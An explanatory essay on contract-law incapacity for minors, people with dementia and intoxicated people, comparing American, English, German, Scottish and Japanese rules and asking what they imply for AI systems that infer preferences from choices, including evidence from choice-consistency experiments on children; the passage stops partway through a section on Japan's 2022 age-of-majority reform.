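# Legal incapacity of minors, mentally impaired and intoxicated people, and what it says about the evidential weight of choices

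## What is legal incapacity, and why would it matter to a system that learns preferences?

Legal incapacity is a doctrine of contract law that lets some people out of their agreements because of who they were, or what state they were in, when they agreed. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and legal capacity is the power to make contracts and other choices that the law treats as binding. Most adults have that power most of the time. LibreTexts' *Capacity*, a textbook chapter on American business law, lists three groups who may lack it: minors (people below the age of majority, whom older legal texts call "infants"), the mentally ill and the intoxicated.

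Judges and legislatures made these rules to settle disputes over deals, but the rules may also matter to the many computer systems that now infer what people want from what they choose. Such a system needs some way to tell a considered choice from a slip. The law of incapacity seems to offer a list of choices to discount, though whether the list is a good one depends on what the rules do and what they are for.

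### One loan, three signatures

Suppose a car dealer offers three people the same bad loan of $20,000 at 25 per cent interest to buy a truck worth $12,000. A seventeen-year-old, an eighty-year-old woman with dementia, and a man who has been drinking since noon all sign it. Lawyers call the dealer the counterparty, meaning the other side of the contract.

The seventeen-year-old can get out of the contract most easily. In most American states a minor is anyone under eighteen, and LibreTexts explains that a minor can generally disaffirm (cancel) a contract before reaching that age or within a reasonable time afterwards. The dealer has no matching right. It usually doesn't matter that the boy is sensible for his age or that the dealer thought he was twenty-five. The main exception is for necessaries, which are goods and services suited to a person's needs. Even someone without capacity must pay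 a reasonable price for them.

To undo the loan, the woman's lawyers would have to show that dementia left her unable to handle this particular transaction, since the diagnosis alone is not enough. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, she can show either that she was unable to understand "in a reasonable manner the nature and consequences" of the loan, or that she was unable to act reasonably and the dealer had reason to know of her condition. If the terms had been fair and the dealer had not known of her condition, a court might have refused to undo the deal once the parties had carried out too much of it, but these terms were clearly unfair. She would be worse off in England, where, as *Incapacity* (McKendrick, 2022) explains, the contract holds unless the other side knew or ought to have known of the incapacity, and a bad price alone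 does not release her.

Courts have the least sympathy for the drinker. If he had no awareness of what he was doing, and the dealer knew it, there is no contract. If he had some idea of what he was signing, he needs a further ground, such as that the dealer got him drunk, that he got far too little for his money, or that the deal was unusual for its kind. The awful terms help his case. He must also act promptly once he is sober.

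A similar case, *Shoals Ford, Inc. v. Clardy* (1991), reached the Alabama Supreme Court. Bobby Joe Clardy, who had suffered from a manic-depressive disorder for fifteen years, bought a Ford pickup in April 1989 with a $10,000 down payment. His daughter had called the dealership that day to warn that buying sprees were a symptom of his illness and that he could not keep up the payments. The dealership replied that if he had the money, it was "none of her concern". His wife sued on his behalf, and a jury awarded her the $6,715.02 of the down payment still outstanding and $18,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

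Alabama treats an insane person's contract as void, meaning it never had effect. Most American states treat such a contract as voidable, at least where no court had already placed the person under guardianship. A voidable contract is valid until the protected party cancels it. The difference can affect people who had no part in the original contract, as the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Hernandez v. Banks* (2013) shows. Patricia Speleos, a woman in her eighties, leased a house to a couple for $500 a month in 2001, with an option to buy it for $50,000. The trial judge found that she was mentally incapacitated when she signed, but neither she nor anyone acting for her ever cancelled the lease. A company that later obtained the house wanted the tenants out and argued that the lease was void. The company was right under a rule dating from 1892, so a doctrine meant to protect Speleos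 would have helped the company instead. The court overruled that precedent and made such contracts voidable, which left the choice to cancel with the incapacitated person or her representatives.

The protected party can also ratify, or confirm, a voidable contract after gaining or regaining capacity, and doesn't have to do so explicitly. In *First State Bank of Sinai v. Hyland* (1987), a farmer had cosigned his son's $9,800 note during a spell of heavy drinking and claimed to remember nothing about it. About six months later, after the bank wrote to him that the note was overdue, he paid $899.18 in interest. The Supreme Court of South Dakota held that this payment, together with his failure to cancel, made the voidable debt binding.

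### Status, function and outcome

The three signers face different kinds of test. The seventeen-year-old faces a status test, which decides capacity by membership of a class. Only his date of birth matters, so no one needs to interview him. Voting ages work the same way. *Mental capacity* (2018), a review article for psychiatrists, notes that status tests are useful where a rule has to be quick and simple across a whole population. The drawback is that they treat a shrewd seventeen-year-old and a reckless one identically.

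The woman with dementia faces something closer to a functional test of whether she can understand and reason about a particular decision at the time she makes it. She might have the capacity to buy a week's groceries but not to agree to the loan. England and Wales adopted a test of this kind by statute in 2005, after the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, rejected a status test as unfair and stigmatising.

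An outcome test judges capacity by whether the choice itself is sensible. The obvious objection is that the result depends on who decides what is sensible. A doctor who proposes a treatment already thinks it is right, so under this test a patient's capacity depends on agreeing with the doctor. *Mental capacity* notes that this tests the clinician's rationality as much as the patient's. The American rule for drinkers still includes something like an outcome test. According to the Restatement passage quoted in LibreTexts, a partly drunk person cannot get out of a deal that "a reasonably competent person might have made".

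One of the article's clinical examples shows how the functional test differs from the outcome test. A 42-year-old woman with severe depression agreed to electroconvulsive therapy, which her doctors also thought was the best treatment for her. She agreed because she had heard it might kill her and believed she deserved to die. She would pass an outcome test, since she made the choice her doctors recommended, but she fails a functional test because she could not properly weigh what she knew. The doctors went ahead only under separate mental health legislation. Anyone trying to learn her wishes from her consent would also have needed to know her reason for it, because the consent was little evidence that she wanted to get well.

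### Systems that learn from choices

A preference learner is a system that infers what people want from their observed choices or feedback. For example, a video service may treat every film someone watches to the end as a sign of their taste. A chat assistant can be trained on ratings, where people mark which of two answers they prefer and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers of that kind. Both systems have only clicks or ratings as evidence, so their inferences about what people prefer can be wrong.

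A system that learns preferences can easily go wrong if it makes the simplest assumption, that people choose what they want. If a six-year-old uses her father's account, for example, the system concludes that he likes cartoon ponies. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a common refinement, which is to assume that people make random errors but pick better options more often than worse ones. More data tends to average out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a man buys drinks for strangers every Friday night, when he is drunk, and regrets it every Saturday. Under this assumption, the system infers that he loves buying drinks for strangers, and each Friday's purchases strengthen that inference.

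So a preference learner needs some account of which choices are mistakes, and it cannot get one from behaviour alone. The man who signs the car loan may want the truck and be choosing well, or he may want to keep his money and be choosing badly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this ambiguity remains even for an observer who can already predict everything a person will do. To resolve it, the learner needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption from outside the data about what counts as a mistake or a real preference.

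Incapacity law is a natural place to look for such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree in these judgments, and they conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. The rules about minors, dementia and drunkenness are arguably a public record of that agreement, and courts have tested them in a great many disputes. A developer who adopted these rules would at least avoid inventing their own theory of who chooses badly.

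### Authority and evidential weight

Contract law is difficult to apply directly to preference learning, though, because courts in these cases rule on a choice's authority, meaning its power to bind the chooser and to oblige others to respect it. A preference learner needs to know the choice's evidential weight, meaning how far it should move an observer's beliefs about what the chooser wants. A choice can have either one without the other.

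The evidential weight of a choice depends on how much more likely a person is to make it if he wants the thing than if he does not. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a customer really wants a truck on the dealer's terms. If a careful, sober adult is eight times as likely to sign when he wants the truck on those terms as when he does not, his signature raises the probability to about 89 per cent. If a drunk man is only one and a half times as likely, his signature raises it to 60 per cent. These ratios are invented, and real ones would have to be found empirically. If a customer is equally likely to sign either way, his signature is no evidence of what he wants, even if it legally binds him.

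A child's choice can lack legal authority and still be good evidence of what the child wants. A nine-year-old girl might tell her teachers, her grandparents and both her parents for two years that she wants to live with her mother. She cannot settle the matter by saying so. But her statements are the best evidence of what she wants, even at her age, and an observer who believed them would very probably be right.

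A case about a will in Jersey seems similar. *Court backs dementia sufferer's wish to disinherit former carer* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the island's Royal Court authorised an official to revoke the will of an 80-year-old man with dementia, to remove a former unpaid carer from it, after finding that he had been consistent in what he said. He could not decide whether his care home, his estranged relatives or an animal charity should have the estate instead. His words were therefore good evidence that he wanted the carer removed but, during the same period, poor evidence of who he wanted to inherit, and a single label for the man as a whole would have missed this difference.

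The opposite mismatch, where a choice is legally binding but is weak evidence of what the person wants, is probably more common. An adult might subscribe to a magazine, let the subscription renew for three years and never open an issue. He owes the money, but his payments are very weak evidence of whether he wants the magazine, since people who have forgotten a subscription pay as punctually as people who enjoy one.

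McKendrick discusses a more troubling example, the 1985 case of Hart v O'Connor. Jack O'Connor, aged eighty-three and of unsound mind, agreed to sell farmland at a price to be set by an independent valuer. The buyer, Hart, had no idea that anything was wrong. On appeal from New Zealand, the Privy Council in London upheld the sale. O'Connor's signature bound him, even though nobody can tell from it whether he wanted to sell.

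| | Good evidence of what the person wants | Poor evidence of what the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| The choice binds | An adult compares three car loans, reads the terms and signs the cheapest | An adult lets a magazine subscription renew for years and never opens an issue |
| The choice does not bind | A child says steadily for two years that she wants to live with her mother | A man in a manic state buys a truck on a spree that is a symptom of his illness |

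A learner that copied the law would do well in the top left and bottom right cells. If nearly all real choices fell into those two, the distinction between authority and evidence would matter little in practice, and the incapacity rules would be a serviceable filter. If many fall into the other two, a learner that copies the law will treat forgotten subscriptions as evidence of what people want and ignore what children choose. The question is therefore whether the legal categories of incapacity are a good guide to when a preference learner should give a choice less weight.

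Only some of the reasons for these rules concern how well people choose. LibreTexts explains the protection of minors partly by their immature judgment. If that explanation is right, a system that learns preferences should take it into account. McKendrick, however, describes the law as a balance between protecting people with limited capacity and protecting those who deal with them in good faith, and the second aim has nothing to do with what the signer wanted. O'Connor's side could have had the sale set aside if Hart had known of O'Connor's condition, even though O'Connor's state of mind and his decision to sign would have been the same.

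The protected classes have also changed over time. McKendrick notes that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, more than half the English population had limited contractual capacity. Married women generally could not make contracts on their own account, and Parliament did not finish repealing the restrictions until 1949. A preference learner that followed the contract law of 1850 in weighting choices would have given less weight to those of nearly every wife in England.

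## When can a minor undo a contract?

Under the American rule in section 14 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a person can take on only voidable contractual duties until "the beginning of the day before the person's eighteenth birthday". A girl born on 10 June 2009 therefore gains full legal capacity at the start of 9 June 2027. Williston, in *Who Is An Infant*, part of his treatise on contracts, traces the extra day to the legal practice of ignoring fractions of a day. Many states have since moved the change to the birthday itself, as Melanie Morris notes in another textbook chapter called *Capacity*. Williston says courts have generally not distinguished between a small child and an intelligent minor who is nearly of age.

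Only the minor, or someone representing the minor, can disaffirm the contract. Page's *Who Can Disaffirm*, from another old treatise, lists people who cannot use a minor's age to escape their own promises, such as the minor's employer or a person who has agreed to buy the minor's land. The seventeen-year-old with the truck loan could tell the dealer he was cancelling the deal, or wait for the dealer to sue and then plead his age as a defence.

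A parent's approval usually makes no difference to whether a minor can cancel a contract. *As NIL Revenue Sharing Continues to Serve as a Recruiting Tool*, a Sports Litigation Alert article about contracts with young athletes, quotes one court's view that a father's assent "adds nothing to the binding force of an infant's promise". Courts do not all agree. The same article cites a federal appeals court that held a child to a magazine's photography contract because a California statute had given the mother the power to consent. LawShelf's *Contracts of Minors* explains that California and New York also let a judge approve a child performer's contract, which limits the child's right to cancel it.

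### What the minor has to give back

A minor who cancels must return whatever is left of the goods. American courts disagree about who bears the loss when little is left, as two cases about used vehicles show.

In *Halbman v. Lemke* (1980), James Halbman, a minor, agreed to buy a 1968 Oldsmobile for $1,250 and had paid $1,100 when the engine broke down. He did not pay the repair bill, so the garage took the engine, and vandals later ruined the rest of the car. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let him recover his $1,100 and charged him nothing for the damage. Most states follow this rule. In *Dodson v. Shrader* (1992), a sixteen-year-old paid $4,900 for a pickup truck, kept driving after a mechanic warned him about the engine, and asked for his money back when the engine blew up. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that a seller who had dealt fairly could deduct reasonable compensation for use, depreciation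 and damage from the refund. Morris places New Jersey with Tennessee in the minority of states that allow such deductions.

The Restatement (Third) of Restitution, published in 2011, sided with the minority. Its section 33 gives the adult a claim for benefits the minor has received, even if the adult knew the minor's age, provided the adult dealt in good faith and on reasonable terms. Preston and Crowther (2012), in *Minor Restrictions*, attack this as a rewriting of the infancy doctrine (the lawyers' name for the minors' rule) through the law of remedies. Their best argument is that a rule based on a birth certificate is cheap to apply, while a dispute over good faith needs witnesses and lawyers, and a teenager may give up a valid claim to avoid the expense. That seems right for sums like Halbman's, since a contested hearing could easily cost as much as the claim is worth.

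The majority rule also makes a cancellation poor evidence of what the minor wanted. The Tennessee buyer drove his truck for about nine months, so he presumably wanted a truck. Once the engine failed, a full refund would have tempted any owner, even one who had loved the truck. A preference learner would be wrong to treat his cancellation as proof of a mistaken purchase, because it mostly reflects the engine failure. Where the minor has to pay for use, cancelling costs money and is therefore slightly better evidence of what the minor wanted.

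In English law, minors can escape a contract more easily than they can recover money paid under it. McKendrick discusses *Steinberg v. Scala (Leeds) Ltd* (1923), in which a minor bought shares in a company and then repudiated the purchase. The court released her from the contract but refused her a refund because the shares had some market value, so she had received something for her money. Since 1987 English courts have also been able to order a minor to return property acquired under the contract, or whatever now represents it, where that is just and equitable.

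### Turning eighteen, and lying about it

The right to cancel lasts for a reasonable time after a minor comes of age, but it often ends without anyone noticing. Morris gives the example of a car buyer who comes of age and keeps driving the car, which ratifies the purchase as firmly as a letter to the seller would. Describing older American law in *When Ratification Is Necessary*, Clark distinguishes contracts that the parties had carried out from those they had not. A former minor who wanted to undo a completed deal generally had to act within a reasonable time. If the parties had not yet carried out the deal, most states did not treat the passing of time alone as a bar to undoing it.

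A nineteen-year-old can ratify a car purchase made as a minor by driving the car every day or by saying nothing. Daily driving is fairly good evidence that they want the car. Silence is much weaker evidence, since many nineteen-year-olds don't know they could ever have cancelled. If a system learning people's preferences counted every ratified purchase as a confirmed preference, it would be too confident about those ratified by silence.

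A minor can usually cancel a contract even if the adult honestly mistook their age, but a minor who lied about it may lose that right. A Michigan statute holds minors to contracts if they signed a separate statement of age. Kansas does so if the minor's own misrepresentation gave the adult good reason to believe the minor was of age. Other states let the minor cancel but allow the adult to sue for fraud, and some let the minor cancel without allowing such a suit. William Prosser, a scholar of tort law whom Morris quotes, complained that this last approach created "a privileged class of liars".

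English courts reached an awkward compromise in two cases that McKendrick compares. In *Stocks v. Wilson* (1913), a minor lied about his age to get £300 worth of furniture and other goods on credit. He sold some of them for £30 and borrowed £100 against the rest, and the court made him account for both sums. A year later, in *R Leslie Ltd v. Sheill*, a minor who had told the same lie to borrow £400 in cash was allowed to keep the money. The judges reasoned that ordering him to repay it would in effect enforce the loan.

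Minors who lie about their age can lose legal protection, but the lie is fairly good evidence of what they want. A twelve-year-old who invents a birth date to open a gaming account may not understand the terms and may later regret the account. But she took some trouble to get in, so an observer has little reason to doubt that she wants to play.

### Eleven waistcoats

The rule so far depends only on the person, but its exceptions depend on what the person chose. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Minors' Contracts* quotes an English judge who said in 1788 that a minor could not bind himself "except when it is for his benefit". Courts have spent much of the time since then deciding what that exception covers.

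The leading case on necessaries is *Nash v Inman* (1908). Inman was a Cambridge undergraduate under twenty-one, which was then the age of majority. Nash, a Savile Row tailor, sold him about £145 worth of clothes on credit, including eleven waistcoats that one judge called extravagant and ridiculous for someone in Inman's position. When Nash sued for the money, Inman's defence was that he was a minor.

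The Court of Appeal required the tailor, Nash, to prove that the clothes suited Inman's condition in life and that Inman needed them at the time, meaning that he was not already well supplied. Inman had plenty of clothes, and Nash had no evidence to the contrary, so Nash lost. The current English statute keeps both parts of the test, and the second refers to the minor's "actual requirements at the time of sale and delivery".

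The first part makes the answer depend on social class. In *Peters v Fleming* (1840), which McKendrick contrasts with *Nash*, the court accepted that a gold watch-chain could be a necessary for a rich man's son. The second part puts the seller in a difficult position, because a shopkeeper can't see what clothes a customer already has at home.

A minor who undoes a contract for necessities still owes a reasonable price for them, which may be lower than the agreed price. American courts first counted food, clothing, shelter and basic medical care as necessities, and many now include what a minor needs to earn a living. According to Preston and Crowther, this exception is for minors whose parents cannot or will not provide for them. If sellers could never recover the price of a meal, a sixteen-year-old living alone might find nobody willing to sell her one.

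This exception is a poor guide for a preference learner, because it enforces the purchases that reveal less about the buyer. If Inman had owned no winter coat and bought one, he would have had to pay for it, but an observer would have learned little about him, because almost anyone in Cambridge in January wants a coat. He did not have to pay for the waistcoats, yet buying them revealed a good deal about his taste, and nobody in the case seems to have doubted that he wanted them. But he may also have bought them because credit was too easy to get or to show off to friends, so the purchase doesn't prove that he was better off with them.

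Contracts of employment are the other main exception in England. They bind a minor if they are beneficial when taken as a whole. In *Clements v London and North Western Railway Company* (1894), a young railway porter had joined the company's insurance scheme and given up his statutory right to sue over injuries. The scheme paid less for some accidents but covered more of them, and the court held him to it. In *De Francesco v Barnum* (1890), the court did not hold a fourteen-year-old girl to a seven-year apprenticeship with a teacher of stage dancing. She could not marry or perform elsewhere without his permission, and he had no duty to find her work or to pay her when she had none. Both workers were minors, so the judges had to decide from the terms of each contract whether it was binding.

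American legislatures have added exceptions of their own. Consumer Law and Practice's *Minority* (2010) explains that a minor in Missouri cannot cancel a contract for medical care or a loan for higher education. Morris adds that some states also protect certain insurance contracts and bank accounts. The usual reason is that firms would otherwise refuse to deal with minors. A seventeen-year-old is therefore bound by a loan for a degree but not by a loan for a truck, though his judgment is presumably the same in both cases. With its exceptions included, the American rule combines a status test with something close to an outcome test. A developer who took from it only the instruction to discount choices made before eighteen would miss the second test.

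### Systems with more than one line

Other countries divide childhood into age bands. Under the German Civil Code, a contract made by a child under seven is void. If a six-year-old buys bread rolls, German lawyers usually treat the sale as valid by regarding the child as a messenger carrying a parent's order.

From seven to seventeen, a young German can make a contract alone if it brings a purely legal advantage. A free bicycle qualifies, but one sold at a tenth of its value does not, because the buyer has a duty to pay. For most other deals, the child needs a parent's consent. A contract made without it remains pending, and the seller can ask the parents to decide. If they don't answer within two weeks, their silence counts as a refusal, whereas an American who made a contract as a minor and says nothing after coming of age may be treated as having agreed to it.

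Under German law, a child's purchase is valid from the start if the child pays for it in full with money that the parents gave for that purpose or for free use. A twelve-year-old can therefore buy a comic with her allowance, but not a phone on a two-year plan. The parents set the budget and leave the individual choices to the child. In 1910, a German court considered the case of a minor who bought a lottery ticket with his own small funds, won, and spent the winnings on a car. It held that the rule did not cover the car, because his parents had only permitted him to spend a few marks.

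In Scotland, people generally gain the capacity to make contracts at sixteen. The Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991 allows a younger child to make a transaction if people of the same age and circumstances commonly make it and the terms are not unreasonable, so a ten-year-old can buy a cinema ticket. A younger child's transactions outside that exception are void.

A Scot has full capacity at sixteen and seventeen, but until he turns twenty-one he can ask a court to set aside a "prejudicial" transaction he made at those ages. He has to show that an adult exercising reasonable prudence would not have made it in his circumstances, and that it has caused him substantial prejudice or is likely to. He cannot do this if he lied about his age to get the deal, or if he made it in the course of his own business. The seventeen-year-old with the truck loan would have a strong case, since few prudent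 adults would have signed it. If he had bought the truck for cash at a fair price, he probably could not undo the purchase.

| System | Age | What binds the young person | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, most states | Under 18 | Necessaries, at a reasonable price, and contracts that a statute protects | The minor can cancel, until a reasonable time after majority |
| England | Under 18 | Necessaries and beneficial employment contracts | Most do not bind unless ratified after majority; purchases of land or shares bind unless the minor cancels |
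| Germany | Under 7 | Nothing | Void |
| Germany | 7 to 17 | Purely advantageous deals, purchases paid for in full with pocket money, and deals the parents approve | In suspense until the parents approve or refuse |
| Scotland | Under 16 | Transactions common at that age, on terms that are not unreasonable | Void |
| Scotland | 16 and 17 | Everything, unless a court finds it prejudicial | A court can set it aside if the person applies before turning 21 |

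The graded systems suit children's gradual development better than a single age threshold does, but they don't solve the problem with the waistcoats. A Scottish fourteen-year-old who buys trainers has made a common transaction. Spending two years' savings on a telescope may not be one, so that sale might be void. A learner that borrowed the Scottish test would trust her choices only where they resembled other children's, and so would learn more about the average fourteen-year-old than about her.

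### Clicking "I agree"

American lawyers recently chose to keep the infancy doctrine when they could have abandoned it. Members of the American Law Institute approved the first Restatement devoted to children on 17 May 2024 (*Restatement of the Law, Children and the Law Is Approved*, 2024). Scott, who led the drafting, explains the decision in *Restating the Law in a Child Wellbeing Framework* (2024). The new Restatement lets minors cancel most contracts because adults may take advantage of them and because their judgment may be poor. It cites research on adolescents in support and mentions the predatory practices of video game and social media companies. Scott adds that minors rarely have a compelling need to make contracts without their parents.

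That last point is harder to accept for online contracts. A teenager may accept several sets of terms in a week, often without a parent in the room. Many of these terms include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Companies have relied on such clauses when minors sue, and the minors have responded that they can cancel the terms.

The results have been mixed. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2008), school students sued the company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, for storing their essays. Their schools required them to use the service, and they had clicked "I agree" to its terms. A federal court in Virginia held that they could not cancel the terms while keeping the benefits, such as a grade for their work. Some students had written on their essays that they did not consent to the storage. Their clicks were binding but gave almost no evidence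 of what they wanted, since the alternative was to hand in no essay.

The distinction between void and voidable contracts, which mattered in *Hernandez v. Banks*, can also determine whether a court or an arbitrator hears a minor's case. A girl known as K.F.C. joined Snapchat at eleven, two years below its minimum age, and later sued the company over its use of biometric data. In *K.F.C. v. Snap Inc.* (2022), the federal appeals court in Chicago sent her to arbitration. Illinois treats a minor's contract as voidable, so the judges held that a contract existed and that the arbitrator should decide whether her age allowed her to undo it.

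A California appeals court took a different approach in *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024). A minor who had bought virtual currency in the game *Apex Legends* cancelled the whole user agreement, including the clause that left such questions to an arbitrator. The court held that a judge could therefore decide whether the cancellation was valid, and it refused to order arbitration. The two decisions are hard to reconcile. The California decision seems closer to the purpose of the infancy doctrine, since a right to cancel protects a minor less if she must first follow the procedure in the contract she wants to cancel.

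The same argument has come up in a dispute over chatbots. In September 2025 a Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot company Character.AI had tried to force her family's claim into arbitration on the grounds that her son had accepted its terms at fifteen.

A parent's signature does not necessarily solve this problem. Morris describes *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park*, in which a twelve-year-old broke his leg at a skate park after a parent had signed a waiver of injury claims and an arbitration agreement. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce the waiver but upheld the agreement to arbitrate, so the boy could still pursue his claim, though in arbitration rather than in court.

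### Parental consent in the app store

Some states now want a parent to decide before a child enters a contract. Texas's App Store Accountability Act, passed in May 2025, requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before anyone under eighteen downloads an app or makes a purchase in one. *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law*, a news report on the first ruling on the Texas law, notes that Utah and Louisiana have passed versions too.

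An app store violates the Texas law if it tries to enforce terms of service against a minor who accepted them without parental consent. Under the infancy doctrine, a company can try to enforce such terms, and the minor has to object to cancel them. The Texas provision doesn't protect a child whose father approved the download without reading the arbitration clause, because it covers only terms accepted without consent.

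The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025, finding that it probably violated free speech. Texas Public Radio's *Texas’ app age verification law allowed to go into effect for now* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a law that would require every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get parental consent before letting a child in.

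The appeals judges saw the same law as a rule about commerce. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), issued on 4 June, the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the law while the appeal continued. It reasoned that even a free app involves a transaction, because the user gives personal data in exchange, and that any minor who downloads one has to accept its terms. In its *Order List* (2026) for 6 July, the U.S. Supreme Court refused, without giving reasons, to undo that decision. None of these orders finally settled whether the law is constitutional.

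Laws of this kind could change the data a preference learner receives. The Texas Act requires app stores to pass a user's age category to developers, so a recommendation system could apply a status test without guessing the user's age. But the Act also makes each download by a minor depend on a parent's decision as well as the minor's. If a fifteen-year-old's phone has no drawing app on it, she may dislike drawing, or her father may have declined the request.

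## Do choices become more reliable at the age of majority?

A fixed age of majority makes the most sense if people choose noticeably better after that birthday than before it. This is hard to check because nobody can directly compare a purchase with what the buyer really wanted. Economists instead use an observable proxy, choice consistency, which is the extent to which one stable preference ordering can explain a set of choices.

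### Three juices and two bags of chips

Suppose a girl has $8 to spend on juice and potato chips on Monday and another $8 on Tuesday, and the prices change overnight.

| | Price of a juice | Price of a bag of chips | What she buys | What she could have bought instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 3 juices, 2 bags | 2 juices, 4 bags |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 2 juices, 3 bags | 4 juices, 2 bags |

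Neither purchase looks odd by itself, but if she always likes having more, no single ranking can explain both. On Monday she passed up two juices and four bags of chips, which is Tuesday's purchase with an extra bag, so she must prefer Monday's purchase to Tuesday's. On Tuesday she passed up four juices and two bags, which is Monday's purchase with an extra juice, so she must prefer Tuesday's purchase to Monday's.

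Economists call the rule she broke the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. If a person's choices show, directly or through a chain, that she prefers A to B, she breaks the rule by choosing B when she could have had everything in A and more. The economist Hal Varian proved in 1982 that a set of choices obeys GARP exactly when someone maximising a well-behaved utility function (a score for how much she likes each option) could have made them.

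Economists can also measure how badly someone breaks the rule. Tuesday's purchase would have cost $7 at Monday's prices, and Monday's purchase would have cost $7 at Tuesday's prices. Each day the girl spent $8 when $7 would have bought something that her choice on the other day suggested she liked better. Her score on Afriat's index is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, where 1 means that she wasted nothing.

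Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, gave a test of this kind to second graders, sixth graders and economics undergraduates. The children came from public schools in Eugene, Oregon, and everyone in class that day took part. Each participant got eleven pages, each listing three to seven combinations of juice boxes and bags of chips. They waited thirty seconds before circling their favorite combination, and could change their choices later. The researchers then picked one page and gave the participant the combination circled on it, so everyone had a reason to choose honestly on every page.

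| Group | Number tested | Average violations, out of 11 | Share with no violations | Average Afriat's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choices | 10,000 | 8.3 to 8.9 | 2% | 0.65 to 0.75 |

The seven-year-olds were about twice as inconsistent as the older groups, but their choices were far from random. The eleven-year-olds were as consistent as the undergraduates. The study included nobody between those two groups in age, so it cannot rule out a dip in adolescence followed by a recovery at eighteen, but it gives no reason to expect one. If consistency were the only concern, a legal line at eleven would fit these results better than one at eighteen.

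How many people pass depends heavily on the test. Harbaugh and his co-authors warn against concluding that only 26 per cent of second graders can choose rationally, since more of them might fail a harder test. They cite one experiment with eight goods in which 57 per cent of 42 college students broke the rule, and another about sharing money in which 9 per cent of 142 students did.

Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (2012), in *Are the smart kids more rational?*, were more pessimistic about children. They had 100 children aged five to twelve make nine choices among combinations of grapes, mandarins and letter-shaped biscuits, and judged their behaviour to be "largely irrational". Their test used three goods instead of two, and 39 of the children were still in kindergarten, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

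Bruyneel and colleagues at Leuven also asked teachers to rate each child's mathematics, language and creativity. They found a link between consistency and mathematics, but only after controlling for language skill. Harbaugh and his co-authors had found no significant link between consistency and mathematics scores among 37 of their sixth graders. Given these mixed results, a developer who wanted to use a simple measure of cleverness instead of age would have trouble choosing one.

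Young children also seem to be inconsistent mainly when they have no strong preference. *What Does It Mean to Choose Rationally?* (2020), an article for young readers, summarises an experiment by Brocas and colleagues in which children aged five to eleven chose between pairs of trinkets. The researchers counted loops, where a child picks A over B, B over C and then C over A. Many five-year-olds made a lot of loops, mostly among trinkets they neither loved nor disliked, but they knew their favourites and least favourites well. Eleven-year-olds, like adults, made almost no loops.

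A preference learner that discounted all of a five-year-old's choices equally would therefore lose good evidence about her favourite toy. It should be more careful with her choices among middling options, partly because other people can steer them. For example, suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. If a questioner has them choose between two of the fruits and then between the winner and the third, they will always end up with the third.

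### Consistent mistakes

A person can pass a consistency test and still choose badly every time. Suppose a fourteen-year-old with acne always buys the most expensive cream because she thinks a high price means a strong medicine. Her purchases fit one ranking, and a learner would infer that she likes expensive cream. But she wants clear skin, and the cheap cream might work just as well. The test only compares her choices with one another, so it cannot detect a false belief that affects all of them in the same way.

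People can also pass without revealing much about their preferences. Harbaugh and his co-authors first tried economics graduate students and faculty as their adult comparison group. These participants knew the theory and admitted afterwards that they had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing violations. Most chose as much as possible of one good and none of the other, because they knew this would pass. Their choices were good evidence that they wanted to look rational, but much weaker evidence of their preferences between juice and chips.

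Some inconsistency, however, is harmless. Someone who barely cares which snack she gets may answer differently from one page to the next, and a learner that gets her ranking slightly wrong will do her little harm.

The tests also leave out temptation and pressure. The children in Oregon had to wait before they circled anything, and nobody was trying to sell them the chips. Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged ten to thirty in eleven countries and found that reasoning reaches adult levels at about sixteen, while self-restraint is still developing after eighteen. On those results, people reach eighteen about two years after their reasoning matures but before their self-restraint does. The seventeen-year-old with the truck loan could probably work out at home that the interest was ruinous, but he might still sign in the showroom with the keys in his hand and a salesman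 beside him.

For a preference learner, this suggests that the setting of a teenager's choice may matter more than their exact age. If a sixteen-year-old has kept the same guitar at the top of her wish list for months, that is probably about as informative as it would be for an adult. A purchase made during a ten-minute countdown sale deserves more suspicion at either age.

### Japan moves the line

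These studies compare people of different ages, so they cannot separate the effect of growing up from the effect of the law. A change in Japanese law allows a rough separation. On 1 April 2022, Japan lowered the age of majority from twenty, where it had stood since the Civil Code of 1896, to eighteen. According to the Ministry of Justice's *The Act Partially Amending the Civil Code (Related to Age of Majority)*, the aim was to encourage young people to take part in society by letting them make decisions about their own lives. Eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds could now make contracts without a parent's consent, but they could no longer cancel those contracts on the ground that they were minors.

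If complaints from nineteen-year-olds jumped after the reform, the change in the law would be a more likely cause than immaturity, because nineteen-year-olds were no less mature in April than in March. Sellers might, for example, have started to pursue customers who could no longer cancel.

Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center collects complaints and enquiries from local consumer centres across the country. The figures up to 2022 come from the Center's *Consumer Trouble among 18- and 19-Year-Olds* (2023). The 2024 figure comes from a consumer-education booklet by Gifu Prefecture (2025), which also reports a fall of more than 700 from the year before. The latest national figure, which the Center released in May 2026, comes from *How Far Should Parents Be Involved in an 18-Year-Old's Contracts?* by SK Shinro, a Japanese careers-advice site.

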